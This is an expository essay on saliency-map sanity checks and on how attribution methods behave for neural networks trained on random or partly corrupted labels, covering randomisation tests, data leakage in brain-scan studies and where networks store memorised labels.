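*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from conflicting test results. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly when the weights are random but well in occlusion tests, which blur the regions a map ranks highest and record how fast the class score falls. In the occlusion tests on three large networks, both methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Most of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the answer, but their two main arguments don't depend on it.

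One argument is about how the test measures change. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, the structural similarity index is

$$\frac{2\mu_A \mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero when $C_2$ is small. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the gradient an unfair advantage.

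The other argument is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. Suppose the lower layers compute $\phi(x)$ and the upper layers turn $\phi(x)$ into a score. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake, no choice of upper weights can make the score depend on that patch, so a correct map must leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to keep influencing the score after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for one unit with random incoming weights. If the inputs in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of inputs, the probability that the smaller inputs outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones is at most about 3%.

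Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry the responses of one layer past the next few layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. A correct explanation should then stay similar too, and a noisier method would get a better result.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that researchers should not rank methods by how much their maps change. This seems right. Their occlusion results are weaker evidence, because blurring the prominent parts of an object will probably lower the score in any good classifier. A method could do well just by finding those parts, without describing the particular network. They also acknowledge that occlusion tests rely on unnatural pictures.

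The two arguments apply differently to the data randomisation test. When a network trains on shuffled labels from scratch, nothing survives in the top-down sense, but noise is still a serious problem. Woerl and colleagues found that gradient maps vary considerably with the starting weights, so a map would change after retraining even if the labels stayed the same. Attributing the change to the labels would also require comparing two networks trained on true labels. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures against random masks, which doesn't show whether the labels caused the change.

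### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) still randomises the weights but measures the result differently. Its smooth version of the test makes 50 noisy copies of the picture, averages each network's maps over them, and then compares the averages. This reduces the advantage of methods that produce noisy maps. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a residual network.

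Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins:

$$\xi = -\sum_{b=1}^{100} p_b \ln p_b, \qquad q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. A fully random network should give a less orderly map, so a good method should have a positive $q$. With this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 verdict. No method did best on every combination of network and data.

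The weakness of entropy as a replacement is that it doesn't depend on where a map's pixels are, so scrambling them leaves the entropy unchanged. Entropy can therefore stay the same when the highlighted area moves from the bird to the sky, or change even though the map still shows the bird's outline.

Hedström and colleagues also randomised the layers from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. Randomising a single layer from either end reduced accuracy to chance, but the maps, including those of Guided Backpropagation, changed faster when randomisation started at the input. Both directions end with the same fully random network, so the order affects only the steps in between.

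The researchers compared the tests by measuring how consistent each test's results were under small disturbances and how much they changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, the original test averaged between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the repaired versions scored highest every time, but often by less than the variation between runs, and none scored above 0.74.

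The maps from every explanation method changed to some degree when the weights were random. Hedström and colleagues therefore say that all the methods pass the test when it is used as a yes-or-no check, the only use Binder and colleagues had endorsed. If so, the test no longer rules out any of the methods in the 2018 dispute, and a user choosing between them needs other evidence.

### How researchers use the tests now

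The parameter randomisation test is still used, usually as one check among several. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the same view of both tests and add that a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

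Recent papers have mostly accepted the criticisms but still use the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the layers in a cascade but leaves out structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also cites their objections and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. One of its methods, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were given random weights. A high value is expected when the convolutional layers are intact, but a value this close to 1 means those three layers hardly affected the ranking of pixels.

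Results can also contradict a method's earlier reputation. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad's map still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the original after the classifier layer was randomised, and 0.81 after the next block was too. The correlation fell to 0.32 once further layers were randomised, and was 0.26 for the fully random network. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 after the first step and 0.18 at the end. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and warns readers about its apparent success at locating diseased spots. The test used 40 pictures of apple leaves and randomised layers from the output down, so surviving activations may explain part of SmoothGrad's result.

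The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the most important tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the lists (5, 6, 5) and (6, 5, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.985, although the highest positions in one are the lowest in the other.

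A network with random weights can also serve as a baseline for a particular network design. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested networks that plan delivery routes by altering the location that an attribution method scored highest. In one design, this changed the network's decision only about 1.7 times as often after training as with random weights, compared with at least 3.5 times in others. Part of what the attributions picked out in that design came from its architecture rather than from learning. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, also compares random networks with each other and explanations with the input itself as further controls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same baseline to language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they found that common quality scores for extracted features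 were often similar in trained and random networks.

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes testing whether the groups of neurons that matter most for a prediction also have the most effect on its explanation. This avoids comparing a trained network with an implausible random one.

The data randomisation test has received less attention than the parameter version, although it tests more directly whether a map depends on the labels. An online catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists only two source papers for it, whereas *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists five for the parameter version. One likely reason is the time it takes. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls the test extremely time-consuming, because a network needs long training and special settings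 to fit random labels. The repairs by Hedström and colleagues apply only to the test that uses random weights.

The DFKI catalogue also says the maps should differ because explanations of the network trained on true labels reflect meaningful features and those of the random-label network do not. This reason is questionable, because the random-label network also computes its scores from the pixels, and an explanation method can do no more than describe that computation correctly. The two maps should differ where the networks use the pixels differently, and the test alone can't establish where that is.

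## Is such an explanation false, or true of the network and misread?

Randomising labels or weights can show whether a map depends on training, but not whether the map misleads anyone. The case that it does, for a network that has memorised "truck" for the photograph of a bird, is an argument in four steps:

1. Readers take an attribution to show why the label fits the picture.
2. When labels are random, nothing in the picture makes the label fit.
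3. The method still marks some pixels as important.
4. Readers therefore come away with a false belief.

Step 3 is secure, because attribution formulas return scores for almost any network. The rest is open to dispute.

### What readers expect from a map

There is good evidence that many readers look for a reason why the label is right. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". Haufe and colleagues find the same hope among researchers. In an example from the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, a model predicts flu and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence, so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the prediction. The marked symptoms can help the doctor decide only if they are related to flu. An engineer looking for a bug may want to know only which inputs affect the output, so step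 1 holds for many readers but not all.

Step 2 depends on what "fit" means. Nothing about a bird makes "truck" the right name for it, but the pixel values that distinguish this photograph from the other training pictures do make the network return "truck". A full explanation of that output would include two facts, that the picture carried the label "truck" in training and that its pixels are enough for the network to tell it apart. A saliency map can partly show the second fact but not the first, because the method never receives the training labels.

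### The gradient is correct

The strongest objection to the argument is that a gradient measures only how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel, not any property of trucks, and that measurement is correct whatever the labels were.

The gradient of network A, which fits four coin flips, correctly describes how the network behaves but doesn't help to predict the next flip. At the point (1, 1) the network's output is −1 and its gradient is (6, 12). Raising the first feature from 1 to 1.01 should therefore raise the output by 0.06, and it does. The output also changes sign, and the class changes with it, once the first feature passes about 1.17, as the gradient predicts.

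The statement is also true only locally. Extending the same slope to the point (2, 1) gives an output of 5, but the network's actual output there is 1, because the slope changes at one of two thresholds that lie between the projections of training points on either side.

This defence doesn't apply to some methods. Guided Backpropagation doesn't return the network's gradient. Integrated gradients has an exact formula, but that doesn't guarantee that a viewer can see what the network relies on. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the watermark received nearly the same importance whether or not the network relied on it.

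### Who ends up with a false belief?

If the gradient is correct, any false belief must arise when someone reads the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with 54 people, who acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's breed predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale.

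| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions, not its maps. Someone who can see that the predicted breed is wrong doesn't need the map to reject the model, and neither does someone who sees a bird labelled "truck". Step 4 therefore fails in the bird example, where the problem looks most absurd.

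It is more likely to hold where readers can't check the label themselves, as with a scan whose diagnosis is uncertain. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations, including ones that follow good practice in the field, and demonstrate this in a user study. The deception doesn't have to be intentional, since Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) lists technical limits and human bias as causes, as well as malice.

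Readers can also make the opposite mistake. In a related test on birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues put all the birds on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, and the maps correctly emphasised the backgrounds. In the user study, most participants who saw maps of a model with this kind of fault said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

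### True to the model, or associated with the label?

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to test their distinction between explanations true to the model and explanations true to the data. In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version of SHAP that is true to the model, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones.

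In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, plus noise. This time the version that is true to the data did better, ranking more of the 40 genes near the top. They conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, and that the one that is true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

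The version that is true to the data does not safeguard against random labels, because it still explains the network's output, even though it takes account of how the input features are related to each other. If the network gives the bird an unusually high truck score, both versions must credit some features for it. The gene experiment had 40 real causes to find, but a model that had memorised random drug responses would also have produced a ranking of genes.

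Haufe and colleagues require important features to be associated with the label. They argue that truth about the model is not enough for most uses of explanations, such as finding faults in data, making scientific discoveries or choosing a treatment. They also object to the usual test of faithfulness, which removes the features marked as important and checks whether the model gets worse. Suppressor variables pass that test even though they are not associated with the label. A map of the memorised bird would probably pass too, because blotting out the pixels that identify the photograph should stop the network from returning "truck".

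In the loan case, suppose somebody accidentally shuffled the bank's records of who had repaid, and the bank's model memorised the result. A rejected applicant could still use a faithful explanation of the model to find out what to change to get a loan from this bank, but the bank couldn't use it to learn what makes people repay. Haufe and colleagues likewise say that explanations recommending changes to the input apply to the model's output and would be "irresponsible to apply to the target itself".

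Both groups make correctness depend on the purpose of the explanation, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ over how often an explanation only needs to be true of the model. That is enough for the applicant, but Haufe and colleagues seem to be right that the biologist and the doctor need more. However, an engineer who wanted to know which pixels the network had used to memorise the bird would learn nothing from the blank map that Haufe and colleagues require.

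### Would the test score give it away?

When a dataset's labels are all random, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network's test accuracy would be no better than guessing, so in practice nobody would get as far as explaining it.

The reply assumes that the test data are independent of the training data. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, showed that networks can predict random labels in the test set when this assumption fails. They took brain scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people and gave each person a random label. They then cut the three-dimensional scans into two-dimensional slices, as researchers often do, and trained three convolutional networks on the slices. When they kept all of a person's slices together, in either the training set or the test set, test accuracy was between 49% and 53%. When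 they divided the slices at random, so that the same person could appear in both sets, it was between 94% and 96%.

The labels were equally meaningless both times. Yagis and colleagues suggest that slices of the same brain are so similar that the test set contained little new information. The networks could label a slice correctly if they had stored the label of the person it came from, but this didn't help with a new person. A map for such a network would presumably mark whatever distinguishes one person's brain from another's. A neurologist who had seen a test score of 95% would have good reason to take those marks for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

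Yagis and colleagues identified nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment that had clear leakage of this or a similar kind and reported accuracies from 90% to almost 100%. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) reports the same problem in a public collection of brain tumour scans, where 79% of the test images have a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. The scans' labels carry real information, so the leakage inflated accuracy less. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points when the researchers kept each patient's images together.

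A map can sometimes help to expose a fault like this. In *More slices, less truth* (2022), a study of heart scans, Grad-CAM marked the structures around the heart, and never the heart itself, in the images with the largest errors. That would warn anyone who knows where the disease should be. But the researchers chose images that the network had got badly wrong, and a user who looks only at successes may not see such a warning.

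### One wrong label in ten

A network that performs well on new data can also have memorised some of its training labels. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, half of birds and half of dogs, and 1,000 of them have the wrong label. A network reproduces all 10,000 labels and also classifies 90% of new photographs correctly. These numbers are invented, but the CIFAR-10 experiments with partly corrupted labels gave similar results.

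The test score doesn't reveal which labels the network memorised. If the test set has correct labels, the score is 90%. If one test label in ten is also wrong, independently of the network's own mistakes, the network agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Either figure could belong to a network trained on perfect labels for a slightly harder task.

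A training photograph of a bird might be labelled "dog". In a simplified network, positive scores mean "dog", and the score is the sum of a general part, which responds to the shapes of birds and dogs, and a memorised part, which responds to this one photograph. If the general part contributes −3 and the memorised part +5, the score is +2 and the network returns "dog". Real networks may not divide so neatly into two parts.

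Let the photograph have 1,000 pixels, 100 of them on the bird's outline. The general part depends only on the outline, which gives each of those pixels −0.03. The memorised part depends equally on every pixel and gives each of them +0.005. An outline pixel then scores −0.025 and any other pixel +0.005, and the total is

$$100 \times (-0.025) + 900 \times 0.005 = 2.$$

The attribution is correct, and its signs show that the bird's outline counts against "dog". But many saliency maps display absolute values, and in such a map the outline is five times as bright as everything else. A reader who takes the bright pixels as the reason for "dog" mistakes evidence against the network's answer for evidence in its favour. This reading would be roughly right for the 9,000 photographs with correct labels, so the mistake is hard to notice.

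Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020. They swapped 10% of the training labels in a collection of bird and dog photographs. A convolutional network trained on these labels had a test accuracy of 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on the original labels. They compared the first network's maps of a mislabelled photograph with those from a network trained with the correct label. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tested, so they concluded that the maps might be no use for finding wrong labels.

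The result is weaker evidence about memorisation than it first appears. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%, so it hadn't fitted every label. If the researchers counted the swapped labels as the right answers, it may have fitted as few as a third of the swapped labels. For a photograph whose wrong label the network never learned, a correct method should give much the same map as before. If a network has one output for two classes, a map of absolute values can also stay the same when the answer changes, because the score for "dog" is the score for "bird" with its sign reversed.

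### How well does the model connect to its subject?

Philosophers of science have long asked how a model that is wrong in places can still explain something. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) starts with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard simulation of a neighbourhood. A piece moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild individual preferences could segregate a city. Claiming that they did segregate a real city requires evidence from outside the model about why its residents move.

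Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what scientists can learn from a neural network more than the network's complexity does. Three networks that are equally hard to interpret illustrate this. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and dermatologists already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but may partly track doctors' decisions to order a test. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its developers offered it as support for a biological theory, although it picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures.

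Random labels are an extreme case, because the link is known to be missing rather than just uncertain. They also support Sullivan's claim about complexity. Network A has ten weights, and anyone can follow its calculation by hand, but understanding it completely doesn't explain why the coin fell as it did.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that machine learning models are grounded in data but that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the models discover. This describes the melanoma network well, but not a network that has memorised coin flips, which has discovered no dependency for a mechanism to explain. We first have to establish whether there is a dependency, and the brain scans show that even a high test score may not be enough to settle this. Even when the dependency is real, its mechanism can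 remain uncertain. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce practically the same observations, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to show that anyone has found the right one.

Some critics reject post-hoc explanations because such explanations simplify the model and so must be partly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that good science is full of deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. On one influential view, an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law assumes that particles don't interact, which makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. But a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, which made a large difference because it shifted blame from motorways to farms.

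Sullivan turns this into a possible test, which is to remove the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant and see whether the model still gives the same decision. Networks A and B are small enough to test this way, and both return −1 at (1, 1). For network A, integrated gradients gives the first feature the smaller share, one third. Setting that feature to its baseline of zero gives (0, 1), where the output is still −1. For network B, the second feature has the smaller share, one quarter, but removing it gives (1, 0), where the output is +1. Network B's attribution therefore fails the test even though it adds up exactly as it should. A careful reader wouldn't call a quarter share irrelevant, but a map that displays only the brightest pixels would leave it out.

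*SIDEs* separates how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world, and also covers whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. The gradient of a memorising network can represent the network well and still be misunderstood. If somebody presents it to a doctor as the reason for a diagnosis, the doctor is not solely to blame for misreading it.

### What the defence from medicine allows

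*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* lists three benefits that an explanation can have without reproducing a model's actual reasoning. Only functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change with the input, is clearly still possible when the labels are random. Network A was fitted to coin flips, but its gradient still lets us predict these changes, within limits.

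Explanations can also improve decisions. The article cites an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the software's output alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Software that had memorised random diagnoses would be right about new patients only by chance, so a radiologist would do just as well without its output or the map.

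The remaining benefit is that an explanation can help justify a decision. According to the article, a good justification need not match the real reason. A manager who rejects a proposal out of self-interest may cite a lack of money, which is still a good reason to reject it. Similarly, a map that happened to mark a real tumour might support a correct diagnosis that the network had reached by memorising. But the article concedes that such a justification is an unreliable guide, since the manager would still reject the proposal if money became available.

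For that reason the article recommends that doctors combine explanations with other information, including how reliable the system is and what data its developers used. This would be enough protection if the dataset were fully random, because the reliability figure would be no better than chance. But if test data has leaked into the training set, the figure itself is wrong. A doctor could follow all of the article's advice, combining a plausible map with a reported accuracy of 95%, and still trust a network that had learned nothing about the disease. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes call for stronger validation from outside the model. For the randomly labelled brain scans, testing the networks on people who were not in the training set was enough to bring the accuracy down to about 50%.

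## Is there anything inside a memorising network to explain?

A network that reproduces all 50,000 random labels of CIFAR-10 contains those labels in some form, and they amount to about 166,000 bits. An explanation from which a reader could recover every label has to be about as long. With ten classes there are $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings, or about $2^{166{,}096}$, but there are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ strings of at most $k$ bits, so fewer than one labelling in a million has a description that saves even 21 bits. Choosing a different language for the descriptions only changes which few labellings have short ones.

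Labels that follow a rule, unlike random labels, can be described without listing them all. For example, each of the 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 can be labelled with the remainder when its sum is divided by 113. Listing these labels takes about 87,000 bits, but the previous sentence specifies all of them.

The count limits only explanations that include the labels, so a short explanation of how a network looks them up is still possible. Network A, which fits four coin flips, projects the point onto (1, 2), compares the result with four thresholds, and adds up the weighted excesses. Only the four output weights depend on the flips, so knowing this procedure without the weights doesn't help a reader predict the labels.

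### The lookup-table argument

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a trained network uses. Ideally, they would break that algorithm down into a circuit, a diagram of simple operations in which every intermediate result has a meaning. In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind argued that pure memorisation cannot be broken down this way.

The team had studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the task to five layers with about 50,000 hidden units, which could reliably produce the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name. But they couldn't explain how these layers did it, and began to ask whether a full explanation was possible.

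They distinguish microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as being LeBron James, is so specific to one input that it is little use for any other. A macrofeature, such as having the first name George, is shared by many inputs. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature helps to predict the output, because a network could use one that did to predict outputs for new examples. The network's intermediate results must therefore be either combinations of microfeatures or macrofeatures that don't affect the answer, and the team thinks a network has no need for macrofeatures of that kind. A hidden unit might output 3 for James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The only complete description of the unit is then a list of its outputs, and the network is a sum of such lists.

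For network A, the lists look like this:

| Point | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | +1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The output weights 2, −8, 12 and −8 turn each row into its label. In the last row, for example, $7 - 20 + 18 - 4 = 1$.

Anyone can draw up such a table for any network if the number of inputs is finite. But in a network that generalises, a column may also have a shorter description, such as that the unit responds to a vertical edge on the left of a picture. The team claims that in a network that purely memorises, the columns have no such shorter description.

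This seems slightly overstated in light of Network A. Its third unit measures how far $x_1 + 2x_2$ exceeds 2.5, and this description holds for every point in the plane, not just the four in the table. The network needs this unit, even though what it measures has nothing to do with the coin flips. A network can't test directly whether its input is the point (1, 1) or the name LeBron James, so it has to build the test from coordinates, pixels or tokens that many inputs share. The intermediate steps can therefore have a general meaning even though the labels are arbitrary.

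Most real tasks mix memorisation with general rules. The team calls this middle case "memorisation with rules of thumb". Adding "s" forms most English plurals, for example, but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Such tasks have useful macrofeatures to find, and the argument applies only to the exceptions. Even the athlete task is mixed, because the last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess. CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels is another mixed case.

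The team considered other styles of explanation and had doubts about them too. One could look for structure in how the lookup is organised, without expecting its parts to mean anything. For example, each hidden unit might weakly predict the label, with the network adding up many independent predictions. But the team knew no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this type, since each one they refuted had similar versions that were harder to refute. They were also unsure how a confirmed hypothesis would be useful. The alternative that interested them was to ask why a network produces an output, in terms of its training data, instead of how it does so.

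### What networks learn from random labels

Earlier experiments had found general features in networks trained on random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) compared the first layer's weights with the pictures. Each unit's incoming weights form a list as long as its input, so the weights and the inputs have principal components in the same space. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the values are uncorrelated, and the first is the direction of greatest variation.

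Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the two sets of directions, if the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero and the starting weights favour no direction. The proof uses symmetry. In a simple case with two principal components, let $u$ and $v$ be a unit's weights along them. If we reflect all the inputs so that their second coordinate changes sign, their distribution stays the same. So does the distribution of the starting weights, and random labels have no connection to the inputs that the reflection could disturb. Training must therefore produce $(u, -v)$ exactly as often as $(u, v)$, which gives

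$$\text{average of } uv = -\,\text{average of } uv = 0.$$

The weights along the data's principal components are thus uncorrelated, so these directions are also principal components of the weights. With true labels the proof fails, because the reflected inputs would no longer match their labels. Alignment still appeared in the experiments with true labels, probably because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the label.

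The alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 other pictures. In some settings the second round went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were true or random, even when the researchers first scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small convolutional network, new first-layer weights drawn at random with the same covariance gave almost the same speed-up. The researchers also sped up training without using random labels at all. When they calculated the filters of three convolutional layers from the pictures alone, training accuracy after 100 steps was 41% instead of 31%.

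In other settings the second round was slower, because units in the later layers had become so specialised that few of them responded to new pictures. The alignment also depends on the pictures and would be the same for any other draw of random labels, so it can't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as "truck".

In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) looked for features that people have names for. They trained Inception V3 on photographs of textures in 47 categories, once with true labels and once with random ones. They then fitted linear probes, simple models that predict a property of the picture from the responses in one layer. The table gives the mean squared error of probes on an early layer, for 376 pictures not used to fit them. Cyan and orange measure colour, and energy and correlation measure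 texture.

| Network | Cyan | Energy | Orange | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The memorising network had the smaller error for cyan and energy and the larger error for orange and correlation. The researchers tested 17 properties during training. The probes worked about equally well on both trained networks for ten of them, but markedly worse on the memorising network for the other seven, including red, orange and contrast.

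Graziani and colleagues conclude that colour and texture help the network memorise. The table doesn't establish this, because a probe can find information in a layer that later layers never use. The comparison with random weights, which could serve as a null model, is also suspect. The share of cyan pixels in a picture lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing one half would give a squared error of at most 0.25. An error of 200,000 suggests that the probe itself went wrong. It is safer to conclude only that colour and texture remain readable in a network that has memorised random labels.

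### Many ways to memorise

Memorising networks can share features in their early layers and still work differently. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random ones. For each class, they searched for pictures that the first network scored as highly as possible, using an image generator to keep them close to real photographs. They compared the other networks' predictions for these pictures. Networks trained on true labels nearly agreed, even when they had different sizes and designs, but networks trained on the same random labels disagreed strongly, even when only their starting weights differed.

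The claim about learning is an overstatement. Accurate classifiers have to agree on pictures that clearly belong to a class, however they work internally, and Woerl and colleagues found that equally accurate networks can have very different gradient maps. The claim about memorising has held up better. The memorising networks in *Memorization in image classification* also disagreed about new pictures. Across different starting weights, a new picture was equally likely to receive any of the ten classes. The networks still became more confident about new pictures as training went on.

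This rules out one simple kind of lookup, in which every network gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, by some measure of similarity they all share. The networks would then have agreed. The same experiments also yielded a formula for the finding that larger training sets need fewer passes, which counts against separate storage of each example. The number of passes through $n$ training pictures before a network fitted 95% of the labels was roughly

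$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

For random labels, $a$ was about 34.7 and $b$ about 75,000, which gives 36 passes for 50,000 pictures but 59 for 3,125. The cause of this difference is still unknown.

### Where the memorised labels are

Several studies have looked for where a network stores its random labels. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a flat surface could separate the classes in each layer of a VGG-16 network trained on partly shuffled labels. At the end of training, the early layers still grouped the mislabelled pictures by their true classes, and only the later layers grouped them by the shuffled labels. Resetting the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak.

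In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) disputed that memorisation happens in the last layers. They trained networks on data with 10% of the labels wrong, and found that returning the last layers to earlier weights hardly affected the memorised labels. They also reset single layers to their starting weights and retrained them on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the wrong labels again, although the layer had not been retrained on the mislabelled pictures. The findings may conflict partly because Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new pictures, whereas Maini and colleagues tracked the memorised labels.

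Experiments on individual units gave a clearer result. Maini and colleagues removed the units most important to the prediction for one picture until that prediction changed. For a memorised label, this often took only about five units, roughly a third as many as for a correct label, and they were scattered over several layers. They then designed a form of dropout that reserves a few units for each training example. Switching off the reserved units cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures from 99% to 3%. An engineer can therefore build a network that stores memorised labels in a known location.

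Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated memorised labels from the rest of a network by examining the directions in which its weights can move. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and its curvature along a direction is how sharply it bends as the weights move that way. For a single memorised example, the curvature tends to be high in some direction, because a small change to the weights makes the network lose the label. But that direction differs from one example to the next, so directions that serve single examples look flat when the curvature is averaged over the data. Suppose there are 100 examples, and a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for all of them, while a private direction has a curvature of 20 for one example and 0 for the others. The average curvature is 1 for the shared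 direction and only 0.2 for the private one.

To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues recorded the inputs to a layer and the gradients at its output. The principal directions $v_j$ of the inputs and $u_i$ of the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, split the layer's weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

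They kept the pieces with the highest curvature and deleted the others. They tested this on a vision transformer (an image classifier with the same type of architecture as a language model) that they had trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised.

| Network | Random labels it still returned | True labels for the same pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
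| After the edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

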